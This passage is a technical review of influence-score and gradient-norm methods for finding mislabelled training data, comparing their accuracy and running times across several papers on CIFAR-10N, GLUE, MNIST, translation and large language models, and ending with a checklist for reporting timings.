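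The three baselines did as well as the influence scores. Averaged over the four sets of labels, the baselines reached between 81.35% and 81.48%, and gradient tracing, DataInf and LiSSA between 81.35% and 81.40%. The two gradient norms averaged 81.7% and 81.8%, and the two self-influence methods 81.0% and 81.2%.

There is a reason to expect the first tie. Chhabra and colleagues computed influence on the training set instead of on separate validation data. At an exact minimum of the plain training loss, such scores would all be zero. These networks used weight decay of some strength $\gamma$, however, so training settles where the average gradient is $-\gamma\hat\theta$. For a last layer without bias terms, putting this into the score with the identity matrix gives, up to a positive factor,

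$$\hat\theta^{\top}g_i=\sum_c q_{ic}\,a_{ic}-a_{i,y_i}.$$

Here $a_{ic}$ is the network's raw output for class $c$, $q_{ic}$ is the corresponding probability, and $y_i$ is the recorded label. The expression is large when the network scores another class above the recorded one, so it is a kind of margin. If the networks had roughly converged, gradient tracing in this experiment was close to a prediction baseline. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about aggregated scores computed from clean validation data.

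Self-confidence, the probability a model assigns to an example's given label, produces the same ranking as training loss if both come from the same model, because cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Influence detected wrong labels better than training loss in Koh and Liang's spam experiment, but that experiment used logistic regression, and it is unclear whether the advantage holds for large image networks.

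The L1 norm differs from self-confidence only by the size of the feature vector. It was about half a point more accurate than self-confidence on all three versions of CIFAR-10N and 0.2 points less accurate on CIFAR-100N. The size of the feature vector may therefore add some information, but the advantage is small and inconsistent.

Another remedy is to leave the data unchanged and alter the training so that wrong labels do less harm. In the comparison by Chhabra and colleagues, ELR, a 2020 method of this kind, reached 92.38% on the Aggregate labels and 91.46% on the Random labels, more than any removal method in the table above. On the Worst labels it reached 83.58%, less than the L1 norm did.

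### Changing how many images to remove

The results in the main table depend on the choice to remove 5% of the images. Chhabra and colleagues also tried removing 2.5%, 7.5%, 10% and 12.5% on CIFAR-10N. Of the five budgets, 5% is the only one at which an outlier detector (one of the two norms or the isolation forest) came first on all three versions of the labels. At 2.5%, none of them came first on any version. They chose 5% after comparing test accuracies, which favours the methods that happened to do well at that budget.

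The individual results also fluctuate. On the Worst labels, LiSSA reached 84.51%, 83.38%, 84.25%, 83.63% and 83.89% as the budget rose. Each larger set of removed examples should include the smaller ones, so a fall of 1.1 points followed by a rise of 0.9 is probably noise. According to the paper's text, the L2 norm had the highest accuracy on the Worst labels, but the paper's table lists 84.51% for LiSSA and 84.48% for the L2 norm.

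Averaging over the five budgets reduces this noise:

| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing | 91.94% | 90.56% | 83.83% |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 91.97% | 90.61% | 84.23% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 92.48% | 90.66% | 84.07% |
| Isolation forest | 91.74% | 90.26% | 83.87% |
| DataInf | 91.90% | 90.44% | 83.86% |
| Self-DataInf | 91.29% | 89.99% | 83.44% |
| LiSSA | 91.88% | 90.45% | 83.93% |
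| Self-LiSSA | 91.63% | 89.45% | 82.76% |

Gradient tracing, DataInf and LiSSA are now within about 0.1 points of one another in every column. The norms still lead, though only by a tiny margin on the Random labels.

The comparison between the L2 norm and Self-LiSSA is the most useful one for judging the Hessian, because the two compute the same self-influence score except that only Self-LiSSA includes the Hessian. Self-LiSSA took 55 times as long and was less accurate on all three versions, by 0.9, 1.2 and 1.3 points. The lower accuracy may be due to LiSSA solving for the score inaccurately rather than to a fault in the exact score.

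### The same datasets in a second paper

Yang and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on RTX 4090 graphics processors, with the same pretrained network, training settings and 5% budget. They report that using the last checkpoint's dot products was more than 100 times as fast as LiSSA, EK-FAC, DataInf or Self-LiSSA. In Chhabra and colleagues' timings on the Aggregate labels, DataInf took only 13 times as long as gradient tracing.

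The next table sets the accuracies from the two papers side by side for the methods they share.

| Method | Worst: Chhabra and colleagues | Worst: Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100N: Chhabra and colleagues | CIFAR-100N: Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 82.27% | 85.66% | 57.36% | 56.41% |
| Gradient tracing, last checkpoint | 83.38% | 86.31% | 60.73% | 60.59% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 82.99% | 86.00% | 61.40% | 61.99% |
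| DataInf | 83.40% | 86.22% | 60.70% | 58.40% |
| LiSSA | 83.38% | 85.97% | 60.48% | 59.24% |
| Self-LiSSA | 83.01% | 85.73% | 59.48% | 61.56% |

On the Worst labels, the two networks trained without removing any examples differ by 3.4 points, more than any method gained in either paper. The second paper's network, trained with every wrong label left in, did better than the first paper's best network did after cleaning. Some unreported difference in training must affect the results more than the choice of method does.

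The ranking of the methods also differs between the two papers. Self-LiSSA was the least accurate method on CIFAR-100N in one paper and among the most accurate in the other. The results agree only for methods that use gradients alone. On CIFAR-100N, last-checkpoint gradient tracing scored within 0.2 points of 60.7% in both papers, and the L2 norm scored between 61% and 62% in both.

Yang and colleagues also tested EK-FAC, which the first paper did not. Accuracy after removal with EK-FAC was 91.76%, 90.47% and 83.25% on the three versions of CIFAR-10N and 59.91% on CIFAR-100N. On the Worst labels, accuracy was 2.4 points lower than without removal. On Animal-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals, EK-FAC took more than 800 times as long as the dot products and reached 80.89%, compared with 81.19% for the dot products. Removal lowered accuracy in eight of the 50 cases in the paper's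 table, although Yang and colleagues describe EK-FAC on the Worst labels as the only such case.

The ensemble of five dropout variants had the highest average over the five sets of labels, at 82.93%. The single model's dot products averaged 82.27%, and its squared gradient norm averaged 82.45%. The ensemble therefore used five times the computation to improve on the best single-model score by about half a percentage point, which was a larger improvement relative to the added computation than any Hessian approximation gave in this experiment.

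### When detection and retrained accuracy disagree

Chhabra and colleagues measured running time and detection accuracy on a toy dataset of 250 points arranged in two half-moons, 20 of them with wrong labels. Detection accuracy here is the share of all points that a method correctly identifies as mislabelled or correctly labelled.

| Method | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
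| No removal | – | 90% |
| Three prediction baselines | 82% | 89% |
| Gradient tracing, LiSSA, DataInf | 82% | 91% |
| Self-LiSSA | 82% | 90% |
| Self-DataInf | 90% | 87% |
| Exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |
| Gradient norms, L1 and L2 | 98% | 87% |

The norms sorted the points best, but removing the points they flagged and retraining gave one of the lowest test accuracies. Gradient tracing, LiSSA and DataInf sorted the points badly, yet retraining after removing the points they flagged gave a slightly better classifier than before. A sorting accuracy of 82% is worse than flagging nothing, which would score 92% because 230 of the 250 labels are correct.

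The test set has only 100 examples, so one percentage point of accuracy is a single prediction, and most of these differences are too small to interpret. The table still shows that test accuracy after retraining doesn't measure how well a method detects wrong labels. A method may remove nearly all the mislabelled examples along with a few correct ones that determine the shape of the decision boundary, or it may miss the mislabelled examples and remove others that didn't matter.

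The same caution applies to a larger test, in which Chhabra and colleagues took 50 ImageNet images from each of 1,000 classes, flipped 40% of the labels and trained a ResNet-18 for ten passes over the data. When no training images were removed, accuracy on the 50,000 validation images was 49.2%.

| Method | Seconds | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing | 23.51 | 51.0% |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 44.68 | 51.2% |
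| Gradient norm, L1 | 44.81 | 51.5% |
| Isolation forest | 103.50 | 50.3% |
| DataInf | 182.30 | 51.5% |

DataInf tied with the L1 norm but took four times as long. The paper gives no standard deviations for this test. An accuracy near 50% on 50,000 images has a standard error of about 0.2 points from sampling alone, and variation between training runs would add to that. The half-point lead over gradient tracing is therefore weak evidence, but the improvement of one to two points over removing no examples is more convincing.

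### Flipped labels in text classification

Kwon and colleagues measured detection directly. They flipped 20% of the labels in four two-class datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA matrices of rank 4. All timings used one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, scoring 4,500 training examples took the following times:

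| Method | Seconds on QQP |
|---|---|
| DataInf | 13 |
| LiSSA, ten steps | 70 |
| Exact inverse of each layer's block | 11,279 |

The exact calculation took more than three hours. Across the four datasets, DataInf was on average 5.5 times as fast as LiSSA and about 1,150 times as fast as the exact calculation. At rank 8, the exact calculation exceeded a 12-hour limit on every dataset, while DataInf took less than 25 seconds.

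The paper reports the AUCs only in plots. Over 20 runs, DataInf had a higher AUC than LiSSA and plain gradient dot products on all four datasets. It also matched the exact scores, and sometimes beat them, so computing the formula more accurately did not help find more errors. This is surprising because DataInf's scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with the exact ones in a smaller version of the model. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the exact influence score was not designed to find wrong labels, or that the damping degraded it.

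*HyperINF* repeated the test on six GLUE datasets, again with RoBERTa-large and 20% of the labels flipped. It used three random seeds and a variant of LoRA that rescales the matrices for higher ranks, with the rank set to 16. The table gives the detection rate after inspecting 20% of the training set, with the rate after inspecting 40% in brackets. Inspecting examples in random order would find 20% and 40% of the errors, and a perfect ranking would put them all in the first 20%.

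| Dataset | LiSSA | Gradient dot products | DataInf | HyperINF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 32% (49%) | 40% (50%) | 40% (51%) | 52% (66%) |
| MRPC | 24% (38%) | 58% (67%) | 59% (69%) | 61% (79%) |
| QNLI | 44% (50%) | 45% (50%) | 49% (57%) | 65% (77%) |
| QQP | 38% (45%) | 52% (62%) | 51% (62%) | 58% (73%) |
| RTE | 35% (48%) | 35% (46%) | 37% (48%) | 42% (58%) |
| SST-2 | 45% (47%) | 67% (72%) | 75% (81%) | 69% (78%) |
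| Average | 36% (46%) | 50% (58%) | 52% (61%) | 58% (72%) |

DataInf's clear lead over gradient dot products has almost disappeared. After 20% of the examples have been inspected, it is two points ahead on average but slightly behind on CoLA and QQP. The largest difference is on SST-2, where both methods' results vary a lot between seeds. One likely reason for the smaller lead is the higher rank, since DataInf's approximation becomes less accurate as layers grow. The measures also differ, because AUC depends on the whole ranking and the detection rate depends only on the top. The two papers' results don't directly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to expect DataInf to reliably find more errors than gradients alone.

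HyperINF does better than both on five of the six datasets. The extra computation seems worthwhile, at least by the paper's own measurements. In a set of 4,500 examples with 900 wrong labels, its average lead of six percentage points over DataInf means finding about 54 more errors. A person inspecting 900 examples at ten seconds each needs two and a half hours, so even an extra minute of computing adds little to the total time.

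However, a more faithful curvature matrix didn't improve detection. At rank 8, *HyperINF* compared its reduced matrix with the full one for each layer. Using the reduced matrix uncovered about as many wrong labels, and more on QQP and SST-2. At rank 16, the full matrix no longer fitted in memory.

When inspection extends from 20% to 40% of the data, DataInf, gradient dot products and LiSSA find fewer additional errors than random selection from the remaining data would. DataInf has missed 48% of the errors after the first 20%. Picking the next 20% at random would cover a quarter of the remaining data and find about 12% of all errors, but DataInf's ranking finds only 9%. Gradient dot products find 8% where chance would give 13%, and LiSSA finds 10% where chance would give 16%. HyperINF finds 14%, compared with 11% by chance.

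The sign of the scores may explain this. A wrong label produces a large gradient, which can happen to point in a direction that helps performance on the validation set. The example then ranks near the bottom of the list, and a reviewer who starts at the top may not reach it. Someone who uses aggregated scores could check both ends of the ranking, though neither paper tests this.

Chhabra and colleagues used a similar set-up to test data selection. They kept the best 70% of the examples and fine-tuned again, so a perfect ranking would discard all the wrong labels and an eighth of the correct ones. The isolation forest gave the best test results on three datasets and tied with Self-LiSSA on MRPC. Chhabra and colleagues say they reused the four datasets of Kwon and colleagues, but they list QNLI where the earlier paper's appendix lists WNLI, so the two sets of results have only three datasets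 in common.

### Where extra computation helped

Schioppa and colleagues measured both running time and detection accuracy on a tenth of the MNIST digits, after giving 20% of them random labels. They trained a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters for ten passes on a V100 graphics processor and ranked the digits by self-influence. They measured detection by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when correctly labelled digits appear near the top of the ranking.

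| Method | Seconds to score | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection, 10 dimensions | 0.2 | 97.2% | 87.7% |
| Arnoldi, 10 directions | 0.2, plus 353 upfront | 95.0% | 84.0% |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions | 1.9 | 98.6% | 93.9% |
| Arnoldi, 100 directions | 1.9, plus upfront work | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| Gradient tracing, last checkpoint | 5 | 98.7% | 94.0% |
| Gradient tracing, ten checkpoints | 42 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
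| LiSSA, ten steps | 4,900 | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| LiSSA, 100 steps, a tenth of the parameters | 32,300 | 98.8% | 94.8% |

LiSSA took almost a thousand times as long as the squared norm from the last checkpoint and raised the average precision by one point. Using ten checkpoints raised it by nearly five points and took 42 seconds. More computation found more wrong labels in this test, but it helped more when used on earlier stages of training than on the Hessian. Arnoldi iteration was less accurate than a random projection with the same number of dimensions. Schioppa and colleagues tested whether small batches caused this by using the full dataset for each Hessian-vector product, and the results hardly changed.

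They found the reverse in translation. They took 4,096 German-English sentence pairs and shuffled the translations of 256 of them. With 20 directions and all layers, Arnoldi iteration reached an AUC of 93.8% and an average precision of 54.4%. Random projection to 20 dimensions reached 85.2% and 28.0%. Using only the last three decoder layers reduced computation but cut the average precision of Arnoldi iteration to 28.5%.

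Arnoldi iteration also did better than random projection when Schioppa and colleagues filtered the noisy ParaCrawl collection and trained a new translation model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest scores. The BLEU score was 30.8 with Arnoldi iteration, 28.6 with random projection and 17.8 with no filtering. But on a large image model, Arnoldi iteration was only slightly ahead, and they conclude that curvature may be unnecessary for that benchmark. Whether the Hessian helps therefore seems to depend on the model and the data, and no experiment so far has shown how to tell in advance.

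Panda and colleagues proposed a newer score, f-INE, which is computed during training. It trains a second model alongside the first to cancel out trends that the two share. The second model brought no visible gain on mislabelled MNIST digits, where f-INE only matched gradient tracing.

It did better on a subtler kind of bad data. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of gradient tracing adapted to language models. The method used gradients from 100 checkpoints and found fewer planted examples with 60 or 80. These examples contain biased text instead of wrong class labels, so the result is only indirectly relevant to label checking.

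### Artificial and natural errors

Researchers who flip labels themselves know exactly which ones are wrong. With 900 flipped labels, the detection rate has a standard error of less than two percentage points within one run, so it can separate methods whose retrained accuracies look the same. Flipping labels is also a good way to catch a broken method, such as a solver whose ranking is no better than chance.

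Experiments with randomly flipped labels are a poor guide to how many natural errors a method will find. A random flip ignores the content of the example, so it often gives an image a label that no similar image has, whereas annotators tend to confuse classes that are alike. Bejan and colleagues found that self-influence ranked shuffled answers in Natural Questions much higher than natural errors. Results were also weaker on chest X-rays than on handwritten digits, so success on an easy dataset may not carry over to a harder one.

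Some tests are easier still because the model never trained on the errors. Schioppa and colleagues trained their translation model on clean data and shuffled the sentence pairs afterwards, and for their large image model they flipped labels in the test set. Neither model could memorise the wrong answers, as a model usually can in real label checking.

Precision also depends on the share of planted errors. When a reviewer inspects the top 20% of HyperINF's ranking, an average of 58% of the inspected labels are wrong. Since 20% of all labels in the experiment are wrong, the method has caught 58% of the wrong labels and flagged about 11% of the correct ones. If these rates held in a dataset with 5% wrong labels, only 22% of the flagged examples would be wrong.

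Experiments on CIFAR-10N can avoid these problems by using the original CIFAR-10 labels to identify the annotators' real errors and count how many each ranking finds at each budget. In their main comparisons, Chhabra et al. and Yang et al. instead report accuracy after retraining, so these comparisons don't show which method finds the most real errors.

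## Why measured running times depart from worst-case bounds

The running times that Chhabra and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10N depart from the order of their bounds in two cases. Gradient tracing, with a bound of nvp, took 0.30 seconds on the Aggregate labels, less than the 0.54 seconds for the L1 gradient norm, which has the smaller bound of np. Self-LiSSA, with a bound of np, took 30.44 seconds, more than the 23.75 seconds for LiSSA, which has a bound of nvp.

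Worst-case bounds don't give running times in seconds, so a measured time can't be compared directly with a bound, although Chhabra and colleagues remark that outlier gradient analysis runs much faster in practice than its worst-case complexity. Most of the differences between the measured times come from factors that the bounds leave out.

### The two reversals

Gradient tracing avoids the factor of v by summing gradients first. When the training set is used in place of validation data, computing every pair would take 12.8 trillion operations, while summing first takes about 512 million. The program almost certainly summed the gradients, because to compute every pair in 0.30 seconds it would have had to run about 90,000 times as fast as the program that computed the norms.

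That removes the expected gap but doesn't explain why gradient tracing was faster, since the norms need only 256 million operations. The remaining quarter of a second probably comes from moving data. A dot product with a fixed vector reads each gradient entry once, while a program that computes norms may write the squares or absolute values to a second array of the same size and read it back. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap on their hardware, where dot products took 0.03 seconds and squared norms took 0.15.

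Arithmetic also has little effect on how long the dot products take. The last-layer gradients take up about 1 gigabyte for CIFAR-10N and 10 gigabytes for CIFAR-100N, and the dot products took 0.03 and 0.28 seconds, respectively. Both times correspond to reading about 35 gigabytes per second and performing only about 9 billion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what a graphics processor can do.

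The Self-LiSSA result is harder to explain because Chhabra and colleagues don't state how they computed the n scores or which steps they timed, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanations are that the program solved for many images at once with large matrix products, or that it cut each solve short. Either would take more work than a single solve, and the np bound doesn't account for that extra work. They can't have run a separate solve of the ordinary length for every image, because 50,000 solves of 23.75 seconds each would take about two weeks. They probably didn't use one solve with the summed gradient either, because that would reproduce LiSSA's ranking, and the two methods led to different accuracies after retraining.

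Self-LiSSA isn't consistently faster or slower than LiSSA. On CIFAR-100N, Self-LiSSA took 95 seconds and LiSSA took 115. Self-DataInf was likewise slower than DataInf on the Aggregate labels and faster on CIFAR-100N. In the timings by Yang and colleagues, Self-LiSSA was slower than LiSSA on all three datasets, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9.

### Gradients computed before the timer starts

Yang and colleagues exclude gradient computation from their timings, saying that the gradients are readily available during training. This is only partly true, because influence scores need a separate gradient for each example at the final parameters.

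On CIFAR-10N, the validation gradient took 61 seconds and the training gradients took 4. This is odd, since the training set is larger, and the paper doesn't explain it. The next table adds these times to the reported ones. Self-influence needs only the training gradients, so the last two rows add 4 seconds instead of 65.

| Method | Reported seconds | Seconds including gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot products | 0.03 | 65.0 |
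| LiSSA | 7.67 | 72.7 |
| DataInf | 11.50 | 76.5 |
| EK-FAC | 22.54 | 87.5 |
| Squared gradient norm | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| Self-LiSSA | 14.57 | 18.6 |

The reported times for LiSSA and EK-FAC are 256 and 750 times that of the dot products, but when the time to compute gradients is added to all three, LiSSA takes only 12% longer than the dot products and EK-FAC 35% longer. The solver still matters for self-influence, because Self-LiSSA takes more than four times as long as the squared norm even with gradient time included.

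The omission also hides most of the computation needed for the ensemble of dropout variants. The timing table sets the ensemble size to one, so it gives the ensemble the same 0.03 seconds as a single model. At 65 seconds per variant, computing gradients for the five variants in the accuracy experiments would take more than five minutes, over four times as long as LiSSA on one model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that computing the ensemble's gradients might take longer.

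### Fewer parameters than the model has

Chhabra and colleagues define p in their complexity table as the number of model parameters, but in most experiments they use only the gradients of the last layer. For the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10N, using only the last layer reduces p from 21 million to 5,120, a factor of about 4,100. If running time grew in proportion to p, the dot products that Yang and colleagues timed would take about two minutes on the full gradients instead of 0.03 seconds, and LiSSA would take almost nine hours instead of 7.67 seconds.

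Detection can still work with fewer parameters. *HyperINF* reports an experiment that trained only the last layer of RoBERTa-large and used that layer's gradients to look for flipped labels. It concludes that these gradients are a reasonable candidate for computing influence.

Chhabra and colleagues use a sparse random projection on CIFAR-100N, with the number of dimensions set by scikit-learn's default rule. For 50,000 examples, the rule gives 9,274 dimensions, so each gradient would shrink by a factor of 5.5. At the library's default sparsity, each new coordinate combines about 226 old ones. Projecting all the gradients therefore takes about 105 billion operations, while computing the norms directly would take 2.6 billion.

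On CIFAR-10N, the isolation forest took almost four times as long as either norm. On CIFAR-100N, all three detectors took between 8.5 and 10.3 seconds, and the forest was the fastest. The CIFAR-100N times may be similar because the timer included the projection, a step all three detectors share that could have taken several seconds.

### Solver steps, loops and trees

Since a Hessian-vector product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, a solve that uses each training example once adds at least another pass over the training set. That pass would take at least 4 seconds on Yang and colleagues' hardware. The 5.4 million products derived earlier for a lightly damped ResNet-18 would take at least seven minutes at the same speed.

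LiSSA can avoid these extra passes if the program has stored the gradients and uses the matrices $g_ig_i^{\top}$. Ten steps over the full training set then take about 20 times as many operations as the dot products alone. But LiSSA took 79 times as long as gradient tracing in one paper and 256 times as long in the other, so the number of steps explains only part of the difference.

Much of the rest may come from handling the gradients one at a time. Chhabra and colleagues adapted code from Kwon and colleagues, who ran LiSSA for ten steps. If the adapted code kept that setting, the solver made 500,000 updates in 23.75 seconds, or one every 48 microseconds. Updating a vector with 5,120 entries takes about 10,000 operations. A processor performing a trillion operations per second would finish these in 0.01 microseconds, so starting each small calculation would take far longer than the arithmetic.

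The two papers even disagree about which method is faster:

| Method | Seconds on CIFAR-10N (Aggregate), Chhabra and colleagues | Seconds on CIFAR-10N, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 3.89 | 11.50 |
| LiSSA | 23.75 | 7.67 |

DataInf was six times as fast as LiSSA in one paper's timings but took 1.5 times as long in the other's, with the same network and number of images. Differences in n, v or p can't explain this ninefold change in relative running time, because both methods had the same values within each paper.

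Subsampling cuts the work of building the isolation forest's trees from about 78 million steps to 0.2 million, and the whole calculation takes fewer than a sixth of the operations needed for the norms. The forest still took nearly four times as long on CIFAR-10N, because following a path down a tree involves a comparison and a scattered memory read at every split, and processors do this much more slowly than they add up a long row of numbers.

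### Whether time grows in proportion to p

Comparing running times on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N tests whether they are proportional to p. The experiments use the same images and the same network apart from the last layer, where p rises tenfold, from 5,120 to 51,200. A running time proportional to p should rise tenfold too. The table shows how many times longer each method took on CIFAR-100N. For Chhabra and colleagues, the baseline is CIFAR-10N with the Aggregate labels.

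| Method | Chhabra and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot products | 18.2 | 9.3 |
| Gradient norm, L1 | 19.1 | – |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 16.3 | 9.4 |
| Isolation forest | 4.0 | – |
| DataInf | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Self-DataInf | 2.3 | – |
| LiSSA | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Self-LiSSA | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| EK-FAC | – | 8.5 |

Only the gradient-only methods in the second column come close to ten. The running times of DataInf and LiSSA grow much more slowly in both papers, which suggests that a large part of their time doesn't depend on p. If the time is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to p, the fixed part makes up about 60% of LiSSA's time on CIFAR-10N and two-thirds of DataInf's. Two measurements aren't enough to confirm a linear relationship, but a fixed delay for each gradient would produce this pattern. The close agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than agreement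 between independent studies would be, because they share two authors and most of their set-up.

The running times of the gradient-only methods grew faster than p in the first column. The projection could explain this for the norms, but no projection was reported for gradient tracing. Its data grew from 1 to 10 gigabytes, so the program may have started to copy data between the main memory and the graphics processor, or to process it in pieces. The published timings are not enough to determine the cause.

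EK-FAC, which Yang and colleagues list at np², gives the clearest test of a published bound. The bound would allow a hundredfold increase in running time, but the measured time rose by a factor of 8.5. The efficient calculation derived earlier rotates each input and output vector separately. Its time should rise by only 12%, because most of its work depends on the layer's 512 inputs. If the program rotated every full gradient matrix, the time should rise by a factor of about 12. The measured increase is closest to the factor of 12, so the program may have used the slower calculation.

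### Dense matrix products on graphics processors

HyperINF has a cubic term in its bound, yet it ran faster than DataInf and LiSSA on a GPU. *HyperINF* compares the time each method takes to apply the inverse Hessian on CoLA and MRPC, two of the text datasets from its label-flipping experiments, at LoRA ranks from 1 to 16. On the GPU, an NVIDIA A100, DataInf came second, and LiSSA took about four times as long as either HyperINF or DataInf. On a CPU, DataInf was the fastest and HyperINF the slowest. These times exclude computing the gradients, and they don't measure how well the methods detect wrong labels.

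A rough calculation shows how HyperINF could run faster than DataInf despite needing more operations. RoBERTa-large has 96 small LoRA matrices in this set-up. With 4,500 training examples and rank 16, HyperINF needs about 12 trillion operations for all of them and DataInf about 28 billion. An A100 can perform roughly 10 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second in ordinary single precision. Nearly all of HyperINF's work consists of large matrix products, so it would need just over a second. DataInf would need 3 milliseconds if it also worked in large batches. If the program instead handles each gradient of each matrix separately, it makes 432,000 small updates, which take more than 20 seconds at 50 microseconds each.

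On this reasoning, HyperINF can run faster than a poorly batched version of DataInf but should run slower than a well-batched one. The way the reported times grow with rank also suggests that the implementation affects them. On the ordinary processor, DataInf's time rose with the square of the rank, although the work its formula requires grows only linearly. On the A100, the times of all three methods hardly changed with rank.

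The graphics-processor times may also be inaccurate because a program normally queues work on the processor and carries on without waiting for the result. *CUDA semantics*, the PyTorch software library's guide to running on NVIDIA processors, warns that timings are inaccurate unless the program waits for the queued work to finish. Without that wait, a timer may record only how long the program took to submit the work.

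One of HyperINF's other tests probably has this fault. HyperINF reports that 20 steps of Schulz's iteration inverted a matrix with 4,096 rows in 0.001 seconds on an A100. Those steps require 2.7 trillion operations, which would take about 0.28 seconds at the single-precision rate above and at least 0.017 seconds even at the A100's peak half-precision rate. The reported time also did not rise as the matrix grew from 16 rows to 4,096, although the work grew by a factor of nearly 17 million.

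PyTorch's built-in inverse took 0.07 seconds at the largest size, which is plausible. If the time for Schulz's iteration was really about 0.28 seconds, the built-in routine was four times as fast, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The same fault may affect the comparison with DataInf and LiSSA, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check.

In the inversion test, the authors' own version of Gaussian elimination took 314 seconds at the largest matrix size, about 4,500 times as long as PyTorch's built-in version, even though both have a cubic bound. The test used randomly generated matrices, so it has no direct connection to wrong labels.

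### Memory limits

A bound on the number of operations doesn't show whether a method can run. TRAK and GEX ran out of memory on CIFAR-100N, but such failures reflect the programs as much as the methods. Yang and colleagues, however, ran GEX on the same dataset with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor and reported a time of 0.28 seconds for one model.

*Speeding up TDA with GraSS* (2025), a set of slides on training data attribution, gives the storage for gradients and an inverse Hessian as order np + p², where n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. For the last layer on CIFAR-10N, this is 1.1 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the gradients. On CIFAR-100N, where p is ten times larger, the total is 20.7 gigabytes, half of it for the matrix. That takes up most of the memory on a 24-gigabyte processor, before counting any temporary copies.

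The same calculation probably explains why the full curvature matrices in the HyperINF experiments fit in memory at rank 8 but not at rank 16. If the program held the matrices for all 96 LoRA blocks at once, they would take up 26 gigabytes at rank 8 and 103 gigabytes at rank 16, while the largest A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Large language models

With large language models, computing and reading the gradients takes most of the time. The next table shows the times *LoRIF* gives for each stage of the projection method LoGRA. The gradient pass includes projecting the gradients and writing them to disk. The last column is the time to score one batch of queries, which has 487 queries for GPT-2 small and 1,000 for OLMo-3-7B (7 billion parameters) and Apertus-70B (70 billion).

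| Model | Training examples | Gradient pass | Building the inverse | Scoring one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 233,000 | 23.5 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 million | 67.5 hours | 13.5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Apertus-70B | 3.8 million | 180 hours | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

For both larger models, the gradient pass takes more than 99% of the total running time. The Apertus run used two GPUs, so the gradient pass's share of processor time is at least as large.

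Even during scoring, loading the stored gradients accounts for about 96% of the time on GPT-2 small, where they take up 575 gibibytes (617 gigabytes). The number of queries has little effect on scoring time, which was 211 seconds with both 487 and 1,000 queries, although a bound of nvp would allow it to double.

Leaving out the Hessian saves almost no time at this stage. Plain dot products of the same stored gradients took 210 seconds on GPT-2 small, compared with 211 for LoGRA, and 781 seconds on OLMo-3-7B, compared with 782. The Hessian had a large effect on quality, however. On GPT-2 small, LoGRA's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.06 for the dot products.

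EK-FAC stored only 2.1 gibibytes of curvature data and reached a higher correlation, 0.39, but it recomputes the gradients for each batch of queries, and one batch took 20 hours. Recomputation alone can't account for this, since LoGRA computed and stored projected gradients for the whole training set in only 23.5 minutes. EK-FAC's implementation probably added to the time as well. The LoRIF paper cites frequent data transfers between processors as one reason EK-FAC's upfront stage took seven hours.

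LoRIF's low-rank storage makes reading faster but sometimes lengthens preparation. On OLMo-3-7B, a version of LoRIF with better attribution scores than LoGRA took four hours longer to prepare and saved about five minutes per batch of 1,000 queries, so it needs 46 batches to offset the extra preparation time. Checking labels with aggregated scores uses a single query, so the time saved would never offset those four hours, though the check might still benefit from the better scores or the smaller files.

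For label checking, the Hessian also affects how many times the program processes the training set. Dot products with a summed validation gradient need only one pass, because the program can score each example and then discard its gradient. A method that estimates curvature from the full training set has to finish that estimate before it can score anything. It must either store the gradients from the first pass, which takes 1.6 tebibytes for OLMo-3-7B with LoGRA, or compute them again. A second pass would take nearly three more days, far longer than building the inverse Hessian. Estimating the curvature from a sample would avoid most of this extra work.

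These language-model experiments tested how well the scores predicted the effects of retraining, whether one more training step on the retrieved examples made the model's answer more likely, and whether those examples were relevant to the query. None of them measured the detection of wrong labels. The running times still apply to label checking, because it needs the same gradients, but the correlations don't show which method would find more errors.

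### What a timing report should state

Readers can compare running times fairly only if a paper reports the following:

1. **The scores and their size.** The paper should say whether it computes pairwise, aggregated or self-influence scores, and give n, v and the number of parameters actually used. It should also name the layers and the number of dimensions after any projection.
2. **Separate times for each stage.** These include the training gradients, validation gradients, projection, curvature matrix, solve and scoring, as well as reading and writing files. If a method reuses gradients from an earlier stage, the paper should still report how long they took.
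3. **Settings that multiply the work.** Solver steps, examples per step, damping, checkpoints, ensemble members and trees can all change the time without changing the published bound.
4. **The hardware and the program.** The paper should give the processor and numerical precision, and say whether the program handles examples in batches or one at a time. It should use equally well-optimised code for every method, or say where it doesn't.
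5. **How the timer worked.** On a graphics processor, the program must wait for queued work to finish before it stops the timer. Several runs, with their spread, would show whether small differences mean anything.
6. **Memory, storage and failures.** Peak memory and disk use belong beside the seconds, along with every method that failed to run and the size at which it failed.
7. **Detection in the same runs.** The paper should report the detection rate at a stated inspection budget, using the same settings that it timed. A solver with ten steps may be fast only because it stops before its ranking is any good.
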